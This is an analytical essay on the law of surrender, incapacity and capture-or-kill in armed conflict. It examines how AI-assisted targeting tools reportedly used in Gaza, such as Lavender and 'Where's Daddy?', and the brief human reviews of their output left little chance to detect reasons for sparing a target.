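Buchan complains that treaties and military manuals forbid attacks on people who have surrendered but do not define surrender. He derives a three-part test from state practice. The fighter must perform a positive act that clearly shows he no longer means to take part in the fighting. It must be reasonable, in the circumstances, to expect his opponents to discern it. The fighter must also submit unconditionally to their authority.

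Many manuals accept that a fighter who lays down his weapons and raises his hands satisfies the first part. They differ on the white flag. The French and Belgian manuals treat it as a sign of surrender, while the American and Canadian ones say it may show only a wish to negotiate. The British manual gives both views. Buchan concludes that a white flag is not a legally recognised sign of surrender, and he worries that some armies are teaching their soldiers to rely on it.

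A fighter who retreats, or who leaves the front and goes home to bed, has not surrendered. When American forces attacked Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait in 1991, the Defense Department defended the attack by citing American marines in Korea, who had fought and won a battle while retreating from the Chosin Reservoir.

The second part of the test puts much of the risk on the person surrendering. According to the American report on the buried trenches, a soldier who fights to the last moment takes the chance that his opponent will not see his signal or will be unable to stop in time. Buchan gives the example of a fast attack at night, when it may not be reasonable to expect anyone to notice an offer of surrender.

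The third part continues after the signal, because someone who has surrendered must obey his captors' reasonable orders, such as orders to lie down or stand still. If he refuses, he becomes a target again. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (2023), a study from a Geneva centre for security governance, also separates attempted surrender from the processing and completion that follow. Someone watching from a distance can respond to the attempt by holding fire, but he will usually need troops on the ground to finish the process.

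Buchan also argues that only people who take part in hostilities can legally surrender, since nobody may target the rest. This is logical, but a civilian whom an army has listed by mistake has no fighting to give up and probably does not know that anyone thinks he has, so his safety depends entirely on the attacker's checks.

An attacker who holds fire may also be tricked. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag. A British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender, and enemy fire killed them. One group of Argentines may have been surrendering while another, unaware of the flag, fought on. If the men who raised the flag fired, they committed perfidy, which Article 37 defines as inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying that trust. The article prohibits killing, injuring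 or capturing an enemy by feigning surrender or incapacity.

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* extends the worry to synthetic images of surrendering fighters. Intelligence staff might also receive a false report that a listed man has deserted. If his group planted the report to lure soldiers into an ambush, that could be perfidy. It probably would not be perfidy if he spread the report himself to stay alive, because he was not using it to kill, injure or capture anyone, though he would still be a lawful target.

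An attacker may take care in case a surrender is a trick, but he may not ignore it. British forces in the Falklands had legal advice that, if still under fire from other enemy soldiers, they could stay where they were and order the surrendering men to come to them, as long as this did not expose those men to crossfire. The danger at Goose Green came from having to walk forward. An aircraft crew out of range would not run that risk by waiting, so they have less reason to treat an apparent surrender as a trick.

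An attacker does not generally have to offer anyone the chance to surrender, even a listed man whose house it is about to bomb. Buchan explains that this is because the fighter must make his intentions clear, and the rule applies however badly outgunned he is. Article 42 makes an exception for someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress and lands in enemy territory. His enemies must give him an opportunity to surrender unless it is apparent that he is engaging in a hostile act. Human rights law might require an offer in other cases, especially where a state controls the area and could detain the person, but Buchan finds the law on this unclear.

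### Asleep, off duty and at home

A combatant in a state's armed forces is a lawful target anywhere and at any time until he is out of the fight. The law assumes that he is always taking part in hostilities. The American Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* lists combatants who are asleep or waiting in line for a meal among the people an enemy may attack. Going home on leave does not change a soldier's status. Article 52 of the Protocol presumes that a house is civilian when its use is in doubt, but this protects the building, and a soldier inside is still a target. The attacker has to consider the soldier's family when he weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

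The Protocol's wording may explain why an unconscious enemy is protected and a sleeping one is not. Article 41 covers a person who "has been rendered unconscious or is otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness", and the word "otherwise" suggests that the unconsciousness must also come from a wound or an illness. The customary rule does not explain the difference in the same way, because it lists unconsciousness as a separate cause of defencelessness, and a man who is fast asleep is unconscious in the everyday sense and cannot defend himself.

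Lawyers nevertheless generally distinguish a sleeping soldier from one in a coma. They usually argue that the sleeper is still in the fight because, unlike the man in a coma, he could wake at a noise and reach for his rifle. This argument is convincing for a sentry dozing beside a machine-gun, but less so for a man bombed in his bed, who could do nothing about the bomb even if he were awake. A better reason is that if sleep protected soldiers, no army could attack a barracks before dawn, and states have never accepted such a limit. An attacker who sees that his target is asleep may therefore consider it a reason for mercy, but he has no legal duty to spare him.

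Being at home matters much more for a person who is not a full-time fighter. A civilian loses his protection from attack only for as long as he takes a direct part in hostilities. Buchan includes preparation for a hostile act and its immediate aftermath in this period. On the conventional view, nobody may attack a farmer who laid a mine on Monday and is asleep in bed on Thursday. Some states hold that if he lays mines often enough, they may also attack him between those acts.

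In 2006, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on a petition against the army's policy of targeted killing. It regarded members of terrorist organisations as civilians who had lost their protection from attack by taking part in hostilities. A civilian who took part once and then left could not be attacked afterwards. But one who had made an organisation his home and rested only between attacks did not regain protection while he rested. Whether a sleeping man is protected therefore depends on what he has been doing for months.

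### A wounded man, a deserter and a doubtful member

The listed man from the earlier example might be lying in bed with a stomach wound, which protects him only if it has left him unable to defend himself. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* states that even an extreme injury does not protect a man who goes on fighting. What counts as fighting from a bed is less obvious, but a commander who cannot stand may still direct an attack by telephone, and if he does, he has committed a hostile act and is a target. An attacker would therefore need to know both how badly the man is wounded and whether he is directing an attack.

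If the man has instead deserted from an armed group, his legal protection depends on whether he has given up his combat role. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) does not require him to announce this and lets him show it by his conduct, for instance by staying away from the group for a lasting period and returning to civilian life. But a man who left on Wednesday has had little time to show anything by Thursday night. He may be a civilian and still look exactly like a fighter visiting his family, in which case the attackers might kill him without missing anything they should have recognised.

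A third man might never have been a fighter. His phone has been in contact with members of the group, and he may have driven them around, treated their injuries or sold them vegetables. In the ICRC's view, he can be targeted at any time only if he has a continuous combat role, which requires lasting integration into the group as a fighter. Carrying supplies to a unit in combat can amount to direct participation in hostilities, but that makes him a target only while he is doing it. Any evidence of which description fits him would come from the preceding months, not from what he does in bed on Thursday.

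When an attacker is in doubt, the law protects this third man more than the other two. Article 50 of the Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat him as one. Article 41 contains no such presumption about wounds. An attacker who is unsure whether a known fighter is incapacitated must take feasible steps to find out, but if he remains unsure, the text does not expressly require him to hold fire. The deserter's case lies between these two, because the doubt is about whether someone who was certainly a fighter has become a civilian again.

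Nobody has fixed how much doubt is enough to trigger the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only if substantial doubt remained after a commander had assessed the information. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* describes the standard of proof as reasonableness rather than a numerical threshold. Even if a program gave the third man a score of 85 per cent, someone would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to kill him on that evidence.

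### Capture or kill

Whether an attacker may kill a fighter he could easily capture has been disputed since 2009. In Section IX of its guidance that year, the ICRC said that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is "actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". It drew on Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the organisation, who had written that soldiers should not wound an enemy they could capture, or kill one they could put out of action by wounding.

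The guidance gives the example of an unarmed civilian sitting in a restaurant and using a phone or radio to pass targeting information to an attacking air force. He is taking a direct part in hostilities, so he is a lawful target. But if the restaurant is in an area that his enemies firmly control, they may be able to arrest him without added risk to themselves or to bystanders. The ICRC expected this to matter mainly in places where one side already has effective control, and to make little difference in large battles.

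Several of the outside experts who had advised the ICRC said the section surprised them. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, subtitled his article on the guidance "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, objected that states had already balanced military necessity against humanity when they agreed on the particular rules. If necessity has already shaped the rule that soldiers may attack enemy soldiers, a lawyer cannot invoke it again to forbid an attack that the rule allows.

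Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, reaches much the same result as the ICRC but tries to base it on particular rules. He relies on Articles 35 and 41 of the Protocol. Article 35 prohibits methods and means of warfare that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and he reads Article 41 as protecting enemies who are completely defenceless and at their opponents' mercy. He concludes that the law forbids killing an enemy when it is manifestly unnecessary because the attackers could just as easily capture or injure him without endangering themselves.

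One of Goodman's test cases is an enemy commander in the shower. Special forces have secured the house, and he has his back to them and does not know they are there. They could seize him, but they shoot him in the back of the head. In another case, soldiers surround a fighter who has lost his last weapon and is crouching on the ground. He shouts that he will not surrender, and they open fire. In a third, a man with a handgun but no food or rope is hiding at the bottom of a well. The soldiers are in no hurry, but they drop grenades on him. Goodman thinks each of these killings could violate the rule, but says a violation need not be a crime.

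In his reply, *Wound, Capture, or Kill* (2013), Schmitt denied that existing law contains such an obligation. The text of the Protocol gives some support to both of them. Article 35 covers methods and means "of a nature to cause" needless suffering, which sounds more like a rule about poisoned bullets than one about whether to shoot a particular man, but it does mention methods as well as weapons. Goodman's reading of Article 41 seems stronger for the crouching fighter, who is arguably in his enemies' power already, whatever he shouts, than for the man in the well, who still has a gun.

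The reading is also harder to defend the further away the attacker is. A man asleep beneath an armed drone is defenceless against it and arguably at its crew's mercy, but so is almost any infantryman whose army has no air defences. If that were enough to put a soldier out of the fight, most bombing of ground troops would be unlawful, which states do not accept. Goodman's examples are more persuasive when somebody is close enough to capture the man.

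Israel's Supreme Court imposed a duty of this kind in its 2006 judgment, though it based the duty on proportionality in Israeli law. The army could not kill a civilian who was taking a direct part in hostilities if it could use less harmful means, such as arresting, interrogating and trying him. The court accepted that the army did not have to attempt an arrest that put its soldiers in too much danger, and that an arrest might expose nearby civilians to more harm than a strike. It thought arrest would be most practical in territory under military occupation. It also required well-founded information about the target before an attack and an independent investigation afterwards. It held that each targeted killing had to be assessed on its facts, and did not declare the practice lawful or unlawful in general.

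Goodman also asks whether Yemen's government could have the CIA bomb a known militant's house, when local forces could easily arrest him, just to avoid the political trouble of imprisoning him. On the traditional view, his status as a fighter would be enough to make him a target. If Goodman is right, someone would have to find out whether an arrest was possible. The pilot couldn't do that on the night of the strike, but a reviewer who has the file two days earlier could ask the local police.

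## What a reviewer can learn from a machine-made target file

A reviewer is unlikely to ask the police about an arrest, or an informant about a desertion, unless something in the target's file gives him a reason to. The best-documented example is Lavender, an Israeli program that became widely known through *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli publication +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call. The investigation rests on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, and had first-hand experience of using AI to produce targets. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

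### From phone contacts to a score

According to the officers, Lavender uses surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost all of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its makers trained it on data about known members, and it scores everyone else by how closely they resemble the characteristics those members share. The army sets a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

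The published examples of such characteristics come from *The Human-Machine Team* (2021), a book whose pseudonymous author +972 identified as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book recommends using hundreds or thousands of them, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. It does not mention Lavender, so that program may use different characteristics. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the unit's data science centre described a machine that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants. He said the army first used it in May 2021, to find the commanders of Hamas missile squads, and that people made the final decisions.

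Four of the officers told +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. B., a senior officer, said this was the peak and that the number changed all the time with the threshold the army set. When it ran out of targets, he said, the army attacked at a lower threshold. At times the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the program then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

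Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A program that has such people among its examples of operatives will mark others who use their phones in the same way. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, adds that a model is likely to reproduce the biases of the people who built it, which narrows the intelligence available to anyone at later stages. A reviewer checking the contents of the file cannot easily notice what the program left out.

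### One entry in ten

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They concluded that it had correctly linked 90 per cent of the sample to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen a particular man.

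Extrapolating the error rate from this small sample to all 37,000 people gives about 3,700 mistakes. If the staff checked 300 people, chance alone could have moved the result by three or four percentage points either way, so the number of mistakes could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000. The threshold probably matters more than chance. A sample drawn at one threshold is weak evidence about the people added when the army lowered it, who by definition resembled known militants less.

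It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so a man can be linked to it without being a fighter. B. took the other 10 per cent to be people outside the military wing. If the staff used "operative" as loosely as it was reportedly used in the training data, some of the 90 per cent were civilians too.

A program can be very accurate about the population and still produce a list like this. Fighters are a small minority in Gaza, and the 3,700 people wrongly listed are about one in 600 of the residents who are not militants. Lavender could therefore have been right about more than 99.8 per cent of ordinary people and still have left the reviewer to find the one in ten people on its list who did not belong there.

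### Checking that the target was a man

For suspected junior militants, the officers said, the army required only one check on the program's choice, that the target was male. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be an error. B. said he had "zero added value as a human". He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, since it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. If the voice was a man's, the army could bomb him, subject to an assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

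Even 60 such checks would have taken him only 20 minutes. He no doubt had other work, but his checks were short because he had only one thing to check.

Listening to the voice would reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to another man. Yet B. said that most of Lavender's errors came from phones the intended target had passed to his son, his older brother or some other man. The check would also miss most of the other errors the sources described, such as flagging militants' relatives, men who shared an operative's name and nickname, and police and rescue workers whose patterns of communication looked like a militant's.

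One of the officers defended the practice. He told +972 Magazine that verifying a senior commander was worth an intelligence officer's time, but that nobody wanted to spare the manpower for a junior militant, and that the army had to live with the resulting mistakes. His account is useful evidence because he was not complaining about the practice. It also shows that the army gave less attention to less important targets. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. If both men are right, the army spent the least time checking the people it knew least about.

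### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the *Guardian* in April 2024 that they did not use an AI system that identified terrorist operatives or tried to predict whether someone was one. The IDF described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. The program's existence is not in dispute, since a military spokesman publicly defended its use that month (UPI, 2024).

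In June 2024 the IDF published a longer account, since updated, which describes a procedure with several human decisions (IDF, 2024). A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the identification. An operational commander who did not help identify the target then decides whether to strike. The rules forbid analysts to treat someone as a lawful target merely because he appears in Lavender. The IDF also says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that the tool makes analysts less prone to error.

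Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did during some weeks of the war. Both accounts can be true if officers broke the rules or their superiors relaxed them. Elliott takes roughly this view. He thinks the military correctly describes what the tools were designed to do, and the officers describe how people used them after the shock of 7 October. He also noticed that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second check. The June statement doesn't give the time an analyst spends on a file, so it neither denies nor admits the 20-second check.

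The officers' and the military's accounts contradict each other on two points. The officers say Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants, while the military says it has no system that tries to predict this. The Tel Aviv lecture supports the officers, though the lecturer may have been describing a different program. The accounts also conflict over whether an analyst independently examined every target. Tal Mimran, an Israeli academic whom Elliott cites, says lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected machine-proposed targets and sent them back. These rejections would be good evidence of real review if anyone published how often they happened and for what kind of target.

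Elliott supports the officers' account with figures on the pace of the air campaign. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in about the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott cites Mimran's estimate that at most 50 military lawyers were assigned to the war. He supposes that perhaps ten were checking targets at any one time, and doubts that they could have done it diligently. But by his own figures each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as B. took. Those 100 hours also ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved the general use of Lavender's lists. The figures are evidence of haste, but they do not confirm the particular check that B. described.

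In a reply beneath the article, Cox, an academic who had been a military lawyer for seven years, objected to building so much on unnamed sources, who may be biased or know only part of the story. +972's sources disagree about dates. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, after which the army stopped it to save bombs. Another said the army did not begin tracking everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. They may have worked in different places and seen different things. Because they disagree, it is uncertain how long the practice lasted and how many people it killed, but the disagreement has little bearing on what the check consisted of.

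Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This partly supports the officers' account of the quality of the data, but not of how long anyone spent looking at it. The 20-second figure is still one officer's description of his own work. Outsiders can't confirm or refute it without a sample of the files and a log of how long reviewers kept each one open, and they have neither.

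### What 206 hours would buy

Reviewing 37,000 files at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. One person could finish in 26 eight-hour days, and ten people in under three. Each extra minute per file would add 617 hours.

Half an hour per file would come to 18,500 hours, which is more than nine years' work for one person or a little over nine ten-hour days for 200 people. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* describes the Israeli targeting directorate as consisting of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. They had plenty of other work, and nobody has shown that half an hour would have been enough. Still, a much slower review would have been possible, though it would have taken a lot of staff time.

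These sums illustrate the scale of the task but do not record what the army did. The 37,000 was a peak at one setting of the threshold, and reviewers may not have opened a file on everyone it included. B.'s colleagues may have been quicker or slower than he was. The army also did not bomb everyone Lavender marked. One officer explained that it would not strike a junior militant who lived in a high-rise, because that would have needed an expensive guided bomb.

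### A correct file on a man who should be spared

Even if Lavender never made a mistake and every man on its list was a fighter, a reviewer would still not know whether the man on his screen was lying in bed with a stomach wound. The score estimates membership, which usually lasts for months or years, so old phone records can be good evidence of it. But surrender and incapacity can begin in a moment, so only recent information can reveal them.

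The table compares what a reviewer would need to know with the two accounts of what he had. The third column follows +972's sources. The fourth draws on the kinds of intelligence the IDF says it uses to identify targets, which include aerial and satellite images, intercepted communications, informants and captured documents. An analyst could in principle consult these, but any given file might not contain them.

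| Reason to hold fire | What the reviewer would need to learn | What the score and the voice check offer | What a fuller examination could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | That he has clearly given up and stopped fighting | Nothing | An intercepted offer, or a picture of him giving himself up |
| Wounds | How badly hurt he is now | Nothing, unless he happens to mention it | A call about his injury, or an informant's report |
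| Desertion | That he has left his combat role for good | Old contacts, which still count against him | A recent report from someone who knows him |
| Coercion | That someone forced him to fight, and how | Nothing: his contacts look like a volunteer's | An intercepted threat, or an informant who knows his family |
| Childhood | His age | Perhaps a young voice | An identity document or other record of his birth |
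| He was never a fighter | What he does for the group, if anything | A score, and the sex of whoever has the phone | A comparison of his name, phone, address and work |

A fuller examination helps most with the last two rows, because a man's age and past do not change within a few days. Cox said that he had reviewed thousands of target files as a military lawyer and had very often found problems that people without his experience would have missed. By his account, this prevented several strikes that would undoubtedly have killed civilians. So a reviewer working from documents can save lives if he has the time and knows what to look for.

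Desertion is harder for a program like this to handle than the table suggests. A man who has deserted an armed group may well change his phone and keep moving house to hide from his former comrades. If Lavender uses the characteristics that the Unit 8200 book recommends, hiding from Hamas could raise his score. One of +972's sources asked whether someone who had left Hamas still counted as an operative, and thought the boundary vague. Another, A., said that the army could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. Under that rule, a reviewer who learned of the desertion might have approved the entry anyway.

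The military's regular updating of the database would help the deserter only if the news also reached whoever holds the approved entry.

A child's age should be the easiest of these facts to put in a file. It doesn't require camera footage, and a program can compare a date of birth with a minimum age more reliably than a tired officer can. Yet one source said that Lavender had marked some minors, because being over 17 was usual for an operative but "was not a condition". If he is right, the army had decided not to set a minimum age. A child who fights may be a lawful target, so sparing him is often a matter of mercy, but a reviewer cannot show that mercy if nothing in the file suggests that the target is a child.

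### Seeing what matters

Wood and Rebera (2026) write in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a targeting system may correctly identify enemy fighters who can be attacked and still miss facts that raise doubts about whether they should be. They give Walzer's naked soldiers as an example. They argue that no designer could train a system on everything that might influence a decision to kill, and that nobody can be sure what an opaque system took into account, because its users cannot see how it reached its output. People can notice something that matters without a rule that tells them to look for it, and it can make them stop even when they are looking for something else.

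Wood and Rebera think that this capacity cannot be written as a set of instructions, and suggest that if it could, somebody would probably have programmed it into a machine already. That inference is hasty, because an army may not want a machine that finds reasons to spare people. A program could flag a date of birth or a recent hospital stay if its owners asked for it. Wood and Rebera's claim is more convincing when applied to reasons like Orwell's.

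In one of their examples, a system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human looks at the video, sees that there is no weapon and prevents a tragedy. He can catch the error because he has the video as well as the system's conclusion. Someone who receives only a name and a score has nothing to check the conclusion against, however wise he is. B. was in a slightly better position because he was listening to a voice, which might have been a boy's or that of a man in pain. It is hard to say whether B. would have noticed, but for those 20 seconds he had some contact with the person whose death he was approving.

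Wood and Rebera also cite Feuer's "Clothing the naked soldier" (*Journal of Military Ethics*, 2024), which discusses such cases on a battlefield where soldiers use augmented reality devices, which lay information over what they see. The Lieber Institute's *Augmented Reality Battlefield* suggests that the devices' greatest contribution may be to verifying targets, because a soldier could call up a lot of information on the spot. This could save a civilian whom the soldier had mistaken for a fighter, but it could also get a naked soldier killed. A man bathing in a river looks like anyone else, but a label giving his rank and unit would identify him as a soldier, just as his uniform would.

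A soldier with such a device can at least see the man as well as the label, while a reviewer with a target file may have only the label. The file will have been put together to establish whether the man is a fighter. A sensible analyst would first cut the kind of detail that moved Orwell, such as who was with the man or what he was laughing about on the phone, because it does not bear on that question.

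More detail in the file would take longer to read, and Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that tiredness, stress and anger use up. A commander who is about to run short may reasonably hand some tasks to a machine. On the meter they imagine, which runs from 100 to 0, a commander who has delegated tasks to an opaque system should end the day close to zero. If she has plenty left, she delegated too much.

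B. said he trusted Lavender because everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine "did it coldly". This is a serious argument, since a grieving officer may see a militant in every file. But while it supports using the program to restrain the officer, for example by making him explain why he wants to strike someone with a low score, it doesn't justify letting him approve a high score after listening to a voice. By Wood and Rebera's test, a reviewer who spends his shift on such voice checks uses little of his judgment.

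### Other systems

The Gospel, or Habsora, is an Israeli program that proposes buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* recounts an earlier +972 report that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". The IDF replies that an analyst must thoroughly examine each suggestion and an intelligence officer must then approve it. The reviewer has to decide whether a building has a military use, so he may be even less likely than Lavender's reviewers to learn anything about the condition of a particular person inside.

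Mimran and a co-author, Gal Dahan, describe another program, Fire Factory, which Israel uses for targets it has already authorised. As Elliott reports their account, the program both develops targets and analyses which weapons could be used against them. Elliott considers this dangerous, because armies normally keep the staff who identify targets separate from the staff who strike them, so that the second group does not choose whom to kill. Cox disagrees. In his experience the two groups work closely together, and separating them would make mistakes more likely. Both could be right, because officers who work together may catch each other's errors, while a program that merges their tasks may leave nobody to do so.

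Schwarz and Renic cite a pace of up to 80 signatures an hour for users of Project Maven, from which the American Maven Smart System grew. At that pace each target gets 45 seconds, more than twice as long as B. said he took. But a signature may come after hours of other people's work or after none, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. The time needed also depends on the kind of target. With a fresh picture, 45 seconds may be plenty to confirm that a tank is a tank. But no picture shows whether a man has a continuous combat role in an armed group, and the user would have to read something to find out.

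By 2026, Israel was using newer systems in its campaign against Iran and in Lebanon. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the military's Matzpen software unit, says that everyone now has the same system with the same data, from headquarters down to the soldier at the front, the pilot or the naval vessel. Bashi praises this for synchronising the force, and it might also help the deserter. If an intelligence officer recorded his departure on Wednesday, a pilot could in principle see it on Thursday night. But an error would spread just as easily, and a pilot could not detect it by checking the reviewer's file against his own screen, because both would show the same entry.

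## The time between approval and impact in strikes at home and at night

If an intelligence officer records on Wednesday that a listed man has deserted, that record can save him from a strike on Thursday only if someone checks his entry again before the bomb falls. According to the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an approved man next came to someone's attention when an automatic alert showed that he had come home.

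### From the alert to the bomb

The alert came from "Where's Daddy?", one of several tracking programs the officers described. Staff copied names into it from lists such as Lavender's. The program tracked thousands of people at once and notified a targeting officer when one of them entered his family's house. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch says only that the tool "purports to determine" when a target is in a particular place. In *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary, 24 Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff speak anonymously about the bombing of Gaza. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), a review of the film, adds that the system used children's words to confirm that their fathers were home.

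In the first two weeks of the war, staff entered several thousand names, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later they added everyone Lavender had marked. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, a reason unrelated to any of the people he added. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to have made.

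While a man is on the tracking list, a program follows his location and nobody has to watch him. If he were injured, the news would have to come from another source and reach an officer who knew he was on the list. When he goes home, the alert gives one officer a chance to decline to mark the house, but the officer learns from it only where the man appears to be.

After approval, the strike might still be hours away. B., the senior officer who described the 20-second voice checks, said the air force would come at 5 a.m. and bomb all the houses his team had marked. A man who came home at 8 p.m. could have gone out again or fallen seriously ill in the nine hours before the strike.

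The officers said that the army sometimes bombed a house after its target had left, because nobody had verified in real time that he was still there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quoted one of them as saying this had happened to him "many times". A soldier in *NAZA* remembered finding a photograph on a man's phone of the man smiling on his balcony with his two young daughters. As *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) retells it, the father had gone out and left the phone behind by the time the army bombed the flat. The soldier said both girls died.

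Nobody has published a count of such strikes, so their frequency is unknown. But a man's location was the one fact the tracking was supposed to establish. If even that could be out of date when the bomb fell, a stomach wound that nobody was looking for was very unlikely to be noticed.

The officers said that in earlier wars, senior commanders were the only people the army bombed at home, and an officer had to know that the man was there at the time. Officers could manage these checks because there were only a few dozen names.

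Using unguided bombs removed one more chance to cancel a strike. Three of the officers said that the army used only these bombs against junior targets, to save the expensive ones. Nobody can steer an unguided bomb away after its release. Dropped from 15,000 feet, the height NATO's pilots bombed from in Kosovo, it would take about half a minute to fall, ignoring air resistance. The pilot is therefore the last person who can cancel the strike, and he can hit a house using its coordinates without seeing the man inside.

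### Reasons for cancelling a strike

Israelis who defend the procedure say that people often cancel strikes. The Times of Israel's *The airstrikes we canceled*, a blog post by an air force reservist, describes a funnel that starts with a request and initial planning, continues through an estimate of civilian harm and a choice of munition, and reaches a senior commander with legal advisers. The aircrew then make the final decision, and anyone along the way can stop the strike. In JNS's *What NAZA really means before the order to strike*, a former officer who took part in dozens of discussions about targets also remembers colleagues changing, delaying and cancelling strikes.

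Most of the reasons they give concern the people and buildings around the target. The reservist says a high estimate of civilian harm can lead to a smaller bomb, a different angle or hour, a warning, or cancellation. The former officer recalls questions about nearby schools and shops and about the time of day when the risk to civilians would be lowest. Staff also ask what makes the target military, and a desertion would be relevant to that question, but by his account they ask it long before an aircraft takes off.

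B.'s account partly agrees with theirs. He said that in the first week his superiors allowed up to 15 civilian deaths for each junior target, and that nobody really counted who was in the house. The limit then fell to five, and his team could no longer bomb a house if the whole family was home. So people in this chain could hold fire late in the process when a rule required it and they had a number to apply it to. No comparable rule required them to check whether the target could still get out of bed.

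Another officer, C., said that nobody minded when a strike fell through, because another 36,000 targets were waiting. The remark was callous, but it suggests that attackers with a long list lose little by sparing any one man. The Joint Chiefs had worried about the opposite, that removing one target could spoil a whole list. However, a man whose strike is called off stays on the list, and he may be killed on a later night when fewer of his relatives are at home.

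The Israeli military "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. Its statement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI, also says that intelligence staff often saw only the early stages of planning and could mistake an estimate for a decision. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* makes the same objection to the film, most of whose witnesses were intelligence officers. The Guardian, which produced the film, replies that some of them took part in final authorisations. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* adds that the 24 witnesses cover different subjects and so do not all corroborate one another.

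These are good reasons to doubt an intelligence officer who claims to know what a commander approved. They are weaker reasons to doubt the reports of strikes on houses whose targets were out, because an officer who learns that a bomb hit such a house can tell that nobody cancelled the strike, even without having attended the final meeting.

### Sparrow's torpedo

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) assumes that autonomous weapons may learn to tell a tank from a lorry but will struggle for years to recognise surrender. He argues that this weakness matters less when little time passes between launch and impact.

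His example is a heavy American torpedo, which may run for forty minutes when fired at maximum range. The enemy ship could surrender during that time. If the ship was a legitimate target at launch and had given no sign of surrendering, its destruction would be a tragedy but not a war crime. Whoever fired the torpedo was responsible for checking beforehand, and nobody thinks the torpedo itself should have detected the surrender.

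Sparrow says that a weapon is on a "tight leash" when it is fast or has a short range, and chooses among a few targets that the person launching it is already observing directly. A weapon on a "long leash" travels or loiters for a long time, or has more freedom to pick its targets, like an unmanned submarine that hunts all military shipping across a wide area. The longer the interval between release and impact, the more recognising surrender depends on the weapon rather than the person who launched it.

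Sparrow raises two objections to launching the submarine even if it is unlikely to meet a ship that has surrendered. If an attacker owes the duty to take precautions to each person whose life is at risk, a low overall risk may not discharge it, because no human has assessed whether this particular crew has surrendered. Using the submarine might also amount to denying quarter, depending on whether the prohibition requires forces to safeguard the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it on purpose. Sparrow compares the submarine with sea mines, which the law does not ban outright even though they cannot recognise surrender either, and he says he remains conflicted.

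The bomb that hits the listed man's house is under very close control if judged by its flight time, which is half a minute rather than forty minutes. But Sparrow also requires someone to be observing the target at launch, and the pilot over the house may see only a roof. The short flight does very little to protect the man if nobody checked for surrender or wounds before launch.

### Launch or nomination

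There is a case for timing an attack from launch, as Sparrow does. Putting a name on a list does not itself harm anyone, and several people can still change their minds until the pilot releases the bomb. Sparrow's submarine has nobody aboard who could do that. If the attack were timed from nomination, an army might seem to be attacking a man throughout a week in which it was only considering whether to strike him.

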